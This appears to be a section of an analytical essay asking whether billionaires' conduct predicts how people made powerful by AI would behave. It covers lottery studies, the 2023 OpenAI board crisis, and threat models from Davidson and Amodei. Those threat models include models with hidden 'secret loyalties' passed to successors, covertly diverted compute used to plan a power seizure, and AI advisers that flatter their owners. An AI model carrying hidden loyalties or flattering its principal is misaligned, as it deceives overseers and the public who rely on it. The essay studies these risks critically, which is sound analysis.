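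Rich households returned many more of the envelopes than poor ones did. In an earlier version of the study, Andreoni and colleagues argued that this didn't show that the rich had better values, because cash is more tempting to someone who needs it and people under financial stress have more urgent things to do than post a stranger's letter. After accounting for these pressures, they found no difference in how much rich and poor people cared about others, and concluded that the main difference was that the rich had more money.

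This evidence supports the first part of the optimists' case, that people do more good when it requires less sacrifice, but not the idea that they become better people in the process. The rich may have behaved better while holding about the same values as everyone else, and a person made powerful by AI might do the same for as long as helping required little sacrifice.

Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy tested rich people's generosity more directly in *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015) by inviting Dutch people with at least €1 million in the bank to divide €100 with a stranger on a low income. When the millionaires had full control of the split, they gave away about 70 percent on average, far more than people usually give in such games. They were less generous when the stranger could reject the offer and leave both players with nothing, even though they then had more reason to make an attractive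 offer.

That fits Herd's view well, since these people treated someone poorer better when that person had no power over them. But €100 is at most a hundredth of 1 percent of what each millionaire had in the bank, and none of them lost influence or status by giving it up. They were also less generous when the other player was a millionaire, so they were apparently responding to need.

People can give much more when they receive money unexpectedly. In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023), Dwyer and colleagues followed 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a wealthy couple. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 in ways that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 on charity. Half had to post their spending on Twitter and half had to keep it private, which made no clear difference to their generosity.

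Participants in a study who received a windfall from strangers gave about 17 percent of it to charity, while most of the 400 richest Americans have given away less than 5 percent of their wealth. The comparison is rough, because the participants knew that researchers would ask what they had done with the money, and receiving a generous gift may have made them more generous. Still, it suggests that not everyone with spare money would give as little as the very rich do. The very rich may be people who dislike parting with money, or it may be harder to give away a fortune you built than money you were given.

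### Power is not the same as money

Winning the lottery can let someone quit their job, but it doesn't give them power over other people. People made powerful by AI would have that power, so the lottery studies could miss the most important change.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues handed out power at random in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They made some participants leaders, who decided how much money they and their followers would get. Leaders could choose options that increased their own pay but reduced the group's total. Those with more followers or more options did this more often. In a second experiment, leaders who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of having more power.

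These experiments are some of the best evidence that power itself makes people behave worse. The leaders had no rivals and nobody could remove them, which makes the result particularly uncomfortable for Herd. But the experiments lasted hours at most, so they can't show what decades of security would do. Leaders with more followers may also have had more to gain by taking, in which case the experimenters raised the reward for selfishness and may not have changed anybody's character.

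### From a million dollars to a billion

No researcher has randomly given people a billion dollars. American lotteries have paid out more than that, but far too rarely for statistical analysis. Cesarini and colleagues limited their main American analysis to wins of up to $1 million. The median billionaire's fortune is about 20,000 times the $100,000 unit that researchers use.

Even a precise result for small prizes leaves the effect of wealth at this scale very uncertain. The Swedish survey's plausible range for moral tolerance runs from −0.024 to +0.034 standard deviations per $100,000. If the effect grew in proportion to the money, $10 million could make moral attitudes 2.4 standard deviations stricter or 3.4 laxer, and either would be an enormous change. The effect probably doesn't grow that way, but nobody knows how it does grow.

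Selection also makes lottery evidence harder to apply. The gap between rich people and everyone else partly reflects how wealth affects the people who actually get rich, but lottery studies measure how it affects people who buy tickets. A competitive founder might respond to a fortune by looking for a bigger contest, while a typical lottery player works a little less and pays off the mortgage. In that case wealth would change people, but it would most change the competitive people we would least want it to change.

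### Testing the secure-power thesis

Researchers can already test some predictions of Herd's claim that secure power improves people. Someone with $10 billion has no material needs to worry about. If security makes people better, those whose fortunes become secure should then give away more and treat people in their power with more restraint.

A good test would follow the same people over time, because comparing billionaires with millionaires would mix the effect of wealth with differences in who becomes a billionaire. It would measure the fraction of wealth each person gives away in a year, because rising stock prices distort the giving share. It would also compare people of the same age, since older people have less time to spend their money and more reason to think about how others will remember them.

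Herd's thesis would gain support if most people's annual giving rose after they sold a company or otherwise secured their fortunes, particularly if they also gave up control, for example by handing their voting rights to independent directors or ceasing to pursue their critics. The thesis would lose support if people gave no more after their fortunes had been safe for decades and spent their extra money on new rivalries.

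Nobody seems to have run this test, and individual cases support different answers. Bill Gates is probably the best example for Herd. He was a famously aggressive competitor in the 1990s, and a US court found that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. He stepped down as chief executive in 2000, the same year he and Melinda French Gates created their foundation, and philanthropy later became his main work. But he was also getting older and had a reputation to repair, which may explain the change instead.

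Elon Musk is the obvious counterexample to the idea that security makes people generous. Few people have a safer fortune or job, yet he has given away little and his political spending has grown. MacKenzie Scott is extremely generous, but she began giving away billions within about a year of her divorce. That is too soon for long security to have changed her, so she was probably generous already.

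#### Managers who became harder to replace

Company managers provide a less dramatic but more systematic test. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that restricted hostile takeovers, making it harder for outsiders to buy a company and replace its managers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, found that managers protected by these laws paid their workers somewhat more. They closed fewer old plants but opened fewer new ones, and their companies became less productive and profitable.

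This partly supports Herd, since managers with less to fear treated the people around them a little better and didn't use their security to build empires. But shareholders paid for the better treatment, white-collar workers benefited most, and the managers may just have wanted an easier life. Karpoff and Wittry (2018) warned that results based on these laws can change when researchers account for other legal developments at the time.

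Founder control seems to have worse effects. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) studied American companies with dual-class shares. As the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership widened, chief executives received more pay and managers made acquisitions that were worse for shareholders. People who seek such control may already differ from other managers, so these results don't isolate the effect of security. Still, security doesn't stop powerful people from enriching themselves at others' expense.

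#### Herd's reply

Herd can answer that none of these people is secure in the sense he means, because billionaires still compete for status and will die. He would expect a man with rivals to act as Musk has.

The reply is fair, but the prospect of death is also one of the main reasons the rich give their money away, so a ruler who didn't expect to die might give less. Status is a harder problem than Herd allows, because a ruler without equals could still compare himself with historical figures or with what his admirers expect of him.

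The reply may also make the thesis much harder to test, depending on which version Herd intends. If people improve gradually as they become safer, lottery winners and billionaires should already have improved a little, and the evidence for that is thin. If people improve only once their power is completely secure, evidence from today's rich can't count for or against the thesis. The only full test would be to give someone power that nobody could ever take back, even if the thesis turned out to be wrong.

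## What limits billionaires now and what AI would alter

Billionaires get most things done by paying other people, and those people sometimes refuse. AI workers could remove that limit, which is the strongest reason to expect people made powerful by AI to behave worse than billionaires do. AI could also give powerful people better information and less reason to fight rivals, which might make them behave better.

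### Money works through willing people

A fortune is largely a claim on other people's work. A billionaire who wants to launch a rocket, ruin a competitor or defeat a tax has to find people willing to do it for pay, and each of them learns something about the plan. They can refuse, quit, work slowly, sue or talk to a reporter, and they can vote for politicians who promise to limit billionaires' power. Even Musk needed engineers to carry out his reported orders to boost his own posts on Twitter and cut off Starlink terminals in Ukraine, and the public heard about the orders because people who knew of them talked.

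Suppose a founder wants to do something disgraceful that takes 200 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing and telling the press. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If software does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance rises to about 95 percent. People don't actually decide independently, because founders pick loyal staff and one objector encourages others. But the plan is still much safer for the founder if few people know about it.

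Employees' objections carry the most weight when the employees are hard to replace. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2024, Google fired about 50 employees after protests against its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. One likely reason is that technology companies had laid off many thousands of people in between, which made programmers easier to replace. AI could therefore weaken employees long before it can do all their jobs, because a threat to quit matters less once the employer has a tolerable alternative.

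### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff

In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within a week. Altman lacked the founder control to overrule the board, and investors had no vote.

OpenAI's directors voted 4–0 to fire Altman, relying partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, a director who was also the company's chief scientist. The report accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that didn't favour the development of safe AI. Piedmont Exedra (2026) described the report in an account of Sutskever's testimony in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman.

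OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest, and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, tried to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). The board then replaced her. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to follow Altman there, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him.

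Sutskever voted for Altman's return. He testified that he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called his change of mind "a Hail Mary". Murati, who had her own concerns about Altman's leadership, has said that the company would have "imploded" without her involvement, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win without realising that she was the one deciding the outcome.

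Investors also had power that wasn't written into the company's rules. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI over several years, but nobody warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the board would fire Altman. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported his testimony that he feared employees would leave en masse and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from going to Google or Musk. Three of the four directors who voted to fire Altman resigned, and jurors saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed new directors.

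The crisis is good evidence that a technology leader depends on people he can't command. If Altman's staff had been pleased to see him go, he would have had no obvious way to return. It is also evidence that a formal check can be weak. The directors had the right to dismiss him, but they couldn't make anybody work for the company afterwards.

They also handled it badly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the review found that the old board had acted within its discretion but had rushed, told no key stakeholders in advance and given Altman no chance to respond. The directors hadn't expected to destabilise the company. The review also found that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal, and that worries about product safety hadn't caused it. That last finding is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's report, and the firm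 was working for a board formed as part of Altman's return. Still, a slower and better explained dismissal might have worked, so this one failure doesn't prove that boards can't control founders.

Many of the employees who supported Altman presumably admired him or feared for the company, but they were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and they would have lost a great deal of money if it had collapsed. Employees' freedom to leave restrains a founder only when they want something different from what he wants, and in this case it protected Altman from the board, whose job was to restrain him.

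If AI had been able to do the staff's jobs, their letter would have been no threat. The dismissal would have stood if the AI obeyed the board, making the board's formal power to remove the chief executive a stronger check than it was in 2023. If the AI obeyed the chief executive instead, he could have kept the company running without the staff or the board.

### Whether the record is too rosy or too grim

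The conduct of billionaires is too optimistic a forecast of how people made powerful by AI would behave where AI removes a restraint, and too pessimistic where it removes a cause of bad behavior.

#### Workers who cannot refuse

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and those people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. An AI workforce might have no such limits. He particularly fears that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Tom Davidson for 80,000 Hours, gave the example of Vladimir Putin, who can't collect Russia's taxes or hold all its guns himself, so he has to care what many people think.

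Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended this argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as participants, such as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and losses for people in one area make losses in another more likely. For instance, a company that no longer needs workers can spend more of its profits lobbying for laws that disadvantage them. This process doesn't require a coup or any intent to harm people.

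Owners could face the same pressure. If AI made better decisions than they did, an owner who insisted on making every decision himself would lose to one who left them to AI. A person made powerful by AI might then keep his wealth while deciding less and less.

Needing helpers doesn't always make powerful people kinder, though. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003) argues that leaders who depend on a few supporters buy them off with private favours at everyone else's expense, while leaders who depend on many people do better by providing things everyone can use, such as roads and schools. A ruler who needed nobody would have no cronies to reward. But AI will probably replace ordinary workers and soldiers before the last few insiders, so a society could spend years in the worst position, with rulers who need only a small group.

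Overall, this difference makes the billionaire record too optimistic a guide to how people made powerful by AI would behave, probably more than any other difference does. It affects every kind of misconduct that takes more than one person.

#### Speed and secrecy

In the same interview, Davidson estimated that if the head of an AI company secretly diverted 1 percent of its computing power, it could be equivalent to having a million brilliant, hard-working people think about how to seize power. No billionaire could hire a million people to do that without anyone finding out.

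Courts and reporters already need time to hold a billionaire to account. About 16 months passed between FTX's collapse and Bankman-Fried's sentencing. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 times human speed, each AI worker would do about 67 years of human work in 16 months, although waiting for factories, experiments and other people would slow it down.

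AI might also make misconduct easier to discover, because software can record everything it does and auditors could use AI to search the records. But outsiders can see those records only if the owner allows it or a law requires it. Without such laws, people made powerful by AI are again likely to behave worse than billionaires do now.

#### Better information

Herd thinks ignorance and incompetence caused most of the suffering under dictators. He estimates that famines from bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though he says the ratio depends on how many of the deaths rulers foresaw and accepted. A ruler with a superintelligent adviser wouldn't make such mistakes, so on this point the record of powerful people would overstate the harm that people made powerful by AI would do.

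One of Herd's examples is Mao Zedong's campaign to kill sparrows, which ate grain but also crop pests. But Mao didn't always lack information. In 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him criticising the Great Leap Forward, the economic programme that was causing a famine. Mao removed Peng and continued the programme, and the famine lasted about two more years. Other officials learned that honesty was dangerous. Some of a ruler's ignorance therefore results from how he treats people who tell him the truth.

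Better information also helps people carry out harmful plans. Suppose a powerful person does 100 units of harm, and AI prevents nine tenths of the accidental harm but doubles the deliberate harm by making plans more successful. The total falls to 29 if 90 of those units were accidental, but rises to 124 if only 40 were. So Herd's conclusion depends heavily on his estimate that blunders cause most of the damage. The proportion among famines may not hold for billionaires, because acts such as cutting off a satellite connection or fighting a tax are usually deliberate.

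#### Advisers that flatter

People already defer a lot to the very rich. When Musk was raising money to buy Twitter, Larry Ellison offered him a billion dollars or whatever Musk recommended, according to messages disclosed in the lawsuit over the purchase. An AI adviser with nothing to gain from its owner could be more honest than people who hope for business, favours or invitations.

Today's AI systems often flatter their users too, and Herd accepts that this comes from how companies train them. He expects it to fade, because a system that can invent things and plan brilliantly must be able to separate truth from wishful thinking. That is a good argument about facts, since an owner whose AI tells him that a faulty rocket is safe will soon learn otherwise. But no similar failure will correct him if it tells him that his critics are jealous or that his workers deserve less, so an AI could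 be extremely reliable about how to get what he wants and still never question whether he should want it.

AI advisers could challenge a billionaire or flatter him, depending on what developers reward in training and what owners ask for. A billionaire who surrounds himself with admirers still occasionally has to meet people who may contradict him, such as an ex-wife, a rival or a judge. If he gets nearly all his advice from one AI system, whether that system flatters him matters much more.

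#### AI that declines harmful orders

Developers could build AI workers that refuse certain tasks, as some human workers do. Amodei says Anthropic gives its model Claude a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. The company also runs separate software that blocks dangerous answers, which adds nearly 5 percent to the cost of running some models. 80,000 Hours suggests training AI to obey the law and having auditors check models for hidden loyalties.

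If these safeguards held against the owner as well as the customers, billionaires' record could be too pessimistic a guide to how people made powerful by AI would behave. An AI workforce that always refused to commit fraud would be a better check than employees who usually go along with it. But the head of an AI company may be able to have a model that refuses retrained to comply, which an employer can't do with an accountant. Davidson also warns of "secret loyalties", where a model appears to serve everybody but works for one person. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

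Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice. In the earlier example, there was an 87 percent chance that at least one of the 200 people would refuse, even though each was very unlikely to. If one model did all 200 jobs and had a 1 percent chance of objecting to the plan, the chance of any refusal would be only 1 percent. Human workforces are safer partly because people differ, and developers would have to create that variety in AI on purpose.

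The more an AI decides for itself which of its owner's orders to carry out, the more the outcome depends on the AI's values rather than the owner's. People who prefer human amplification hoped to avoid this problem.

#### Less rivalry and scarcity

If competition causes much of the bad behaviour of the rich, someone with no rivals would behave better than their record suggests. 80,000 Hours accepts part of this argument, although it considers concentrated power very dangerous. It notes that autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so a leader guaranteed to stay in power forever would have no rational reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech, though they could still do so out of spite or fanaticism.

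The race to build superintelligence could make rivalry worse. If people believe that the first to build it will win everything permanently, they have more reason to take risks and attack one another than any billionaire has today, because a founder who loses a market can usually start another company. Billionaires' record therefore probably understates how badly people would behave during the race, even if it overstates how badly they would behave afterward.

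#### Longer lives

Death limits how long any billionaire can cause harm, and heirs often have other plans. Amodei thinks AI-driven medicine may greatly lengthen human life. AI systems could also go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after he died.

Whether a longer life makes a ruler more dangerous depends on how he changes over time. If he has a constant 0.5 percent chance each year of doing something terrible and irreversible, the total risk is about 10 percent over 20 years and about 78 percent over 300. But if he improves with time, as the secure-power thesis predicts, the yearly risk falls. If it starts at 0.5 percent and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the total never goes above about 10 percent, however long he lives.

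There is little evidence that secure people keep improving, so it seems safer to treat short human lives as a protection and the billionaire record as too optimistic on this point. But an amplified person would live with the consequences of his decisions for longer, which might make him more careful about the distant future.

### Bought influence and AI persuasion

A billionaire who wants to change voters' minds can buy advertisements, which do little in most general elections, or pay canvassers, who can each visit only a limited number of homes. AI can argue with millions of people at once. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

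The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience. Amodei worries that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their users, and that an assistant with years of information about someone could shape nearly all of that person's opinions.

Hidden persuasion may be much weaker than open persuasion, though. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) reported that a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

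If the same holds for other issues and other chatbots, people have some protection, because they can stop using a chatbot if they notice it campaigning. That protection would be incomplete, since an owner could accept a greater risk of discovery and make the chatbot bring up politics more often. An eight-week experiment also can't measure the effect of an assistant that someone has trusted for ten years.

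A 1-point effect would rarely decide an election. Suppose half of voters use the same assistant, and it covertly moves their support for a ballot measure by 1 point. Overall support would change by half a point, which is enough to reverse a 50.4 to 49.6 result but not the defeat of California's wealth tax or the passage of the ban on new property taxes.

Open persuasion that shifted opinion by about 21 points would change this, but experimenters can get people to sit through an argument and campaigns often can't. Opponents would also have persuasive AI, unless one side controlled the best systems. Billionaires' record of frequent election failures therefore somewhat understates what the owners of AI could achieve, though nobody has yet shown that those owners could win elections at will.

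### Many amplified people or only a few

If AI made everyone more capable by the same amount, billionaires would be a poor model for the people it empowered, because billionaires' power is relative. Someone who used a superb AI lawyer to sue a neighbour would face an equally good one. People could do far more than they can now but would be no better able to dominate one another, much as a modern office worker has more technology than a Victorian factory owner but no servants.

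Destruction is an exception. Amodei worries about large actors seizing power, which takes more strength than everyone else has, and about small actors causing destruction, which may take little strength if attacking is much easier than defending. If everybody could make a deadly virus, the average person's kindness would hardly matter, because even one person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. Terrorists and mass murderers would then be better evidence about the danger than billionaires.

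Giving everyone access to the same AI wouldn't make them equally powerful, because running it costs money. Suppose an AI worker costs $10,000 a year. A household with that much to spare could run one. A billionaire with the median fortune of $2 billion could run 10,000 on a 5 percent annual return. At the same return, a person with $1 trillion could run five million, more than three times Amazon's workforce. The same money would hire a tenth as many people at $100,000 each, and they could refuse to do what they were asked.

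Davidson gives several reasons to expect even greater inequality. Building the best models is very expensive, while serving another customer costs little, which favours a few large companies. Governments may also merge AI projects for security. Above all, the first developer to automate its own research could improve its systems much faster than its competitors, turning a small lead into a very large one.

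The leading company might come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose a company produces 1 percent of the world's output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the world grows by 5 percent a year. It would produce half of all output after about seven years and 99 percent after about fourteen. 80,000 Hours considers this possible but lists many complications, and the company would have to keep its monopoly the whole time.

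Short of that, billionaires are a much better model for a few owners who have far more powerful AI than everyone else but still compete with one another. Those owners would have the wealth, the rivals and most of the temptations that the richest people have now.

### Founders as the first people amplified

The heads of AI companies can use their best systems before anybody else, so they may be the first people whom AI makes far more powerful. If so, evidence about technology founders, such as their support for redistribution and their dislike of unions, would apply to some of these people directly and not just by analogy. Evidence about heirs and property developers would matter much less.

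The group made powerful by AI would also be very small. If half a dozen company heads gained that power first, studying those six closely would be more useful than knowing the average generosity of 400 rich Americans. Of the six, Musk has the most secure control of his company.

OpenAI's founders argued early on about whether one person should have control. Sutskever testified that when they discussed raising money in 2017, Musk didn't object to a for-profit company but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests. Altman testified that the other founders felt no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any task), according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also said that Musk wanted that control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman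 and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so he had a reason to make Musk look grasping. Musk presents himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. But Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman, supported the claim that Musk insisted on control. If Altman's account of the children is also right, Musk wanted his control to outlast him, and a longer life would have let him keep it for longer.

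Altman never got formal control either, yet he is hard to remove. The directors who took part in the vote to remove him were unanimous, but he returned as CEO and later rejoined the board. Most of those who voted against him left the board.

Amodei, who runs an AI company, ranks such companies among the main dangers, behind several kinds of government, though he calls this "somewhat awkward." He thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for them. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. The proposal is sensible and a mildly encouraging sign about Amodei, but it would be more encouraging if someone at each company could stop the chief executive from breaking the promise.

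AI could also make people other than founders powerful. Davidson points out that anybody with enough access to a company's systems might run a secret project, including an engineer nobody has heard of. We would learn little about that engineer from billionaires, because the engineer wouldn't have gone through the competition that produces them.

### Whether governments would step in

This evidence may overestimate how much freedom a founder made powerful by AI would have, because governments can act against companies that grow too powerful. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2 percent of US output, by Amodei's figures, but the Supreme Court still upheld the break-up of his company, Standard Oil, in 1911. He got richer anyway, because shares in the separate companies rose. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped a record share sale by Jack Ma's payments company, Ant Group, days after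 he criticised them in a speech. He later gave up control of the company.

The US government has already intervened against an AI developer. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful model, Fable 5, over security concerns, barring foreign nationals inside or outside the country from using it. A related model, Mythos 5, faced restrictions too. Fortune (2026) reported that two weeks later the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored global access. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

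The episode supports the view that a founder with powerful AI would still have to obey the state. 80,000 Hours points out that politicians, other companies and voters would all have reason to resist a takeover by a few AI owners, because almost everyone who has power now would lose it. Owners might also hesitate to attempt a takeover with AI that could turn on them. Amodei notes that AI companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to build for a takeover would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

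But officials could restrict Fable because Anthropic was selling it openly. They would find it much harder to restrict an undisclosed system that a company used only internally. Restrictions on customers can also widen the gap between a company's leaders and everyone else. Herd sees the controls on Fable as a sign that governments won't let the public have the most capable AI, which would make an equal future less likely.

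Governments may also become less willing to act as they come to depend on AI companies. Amodei says AI datacentres already account for a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties the government's interests to the industry's. If AI companies eventually paid most of a country's taxes, shutting one down would be very costly for its leaders, and elections every few years might not replace those leaders in time.

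If officials took charge of the best AI to stop a founder from misusing it, they could misuse it themselves, and they already command police and an army. The first person made overwhelmingly powerful by AI might then be a president, and the history of rulers would be a better guide to his behaviour than the history of billionaires.
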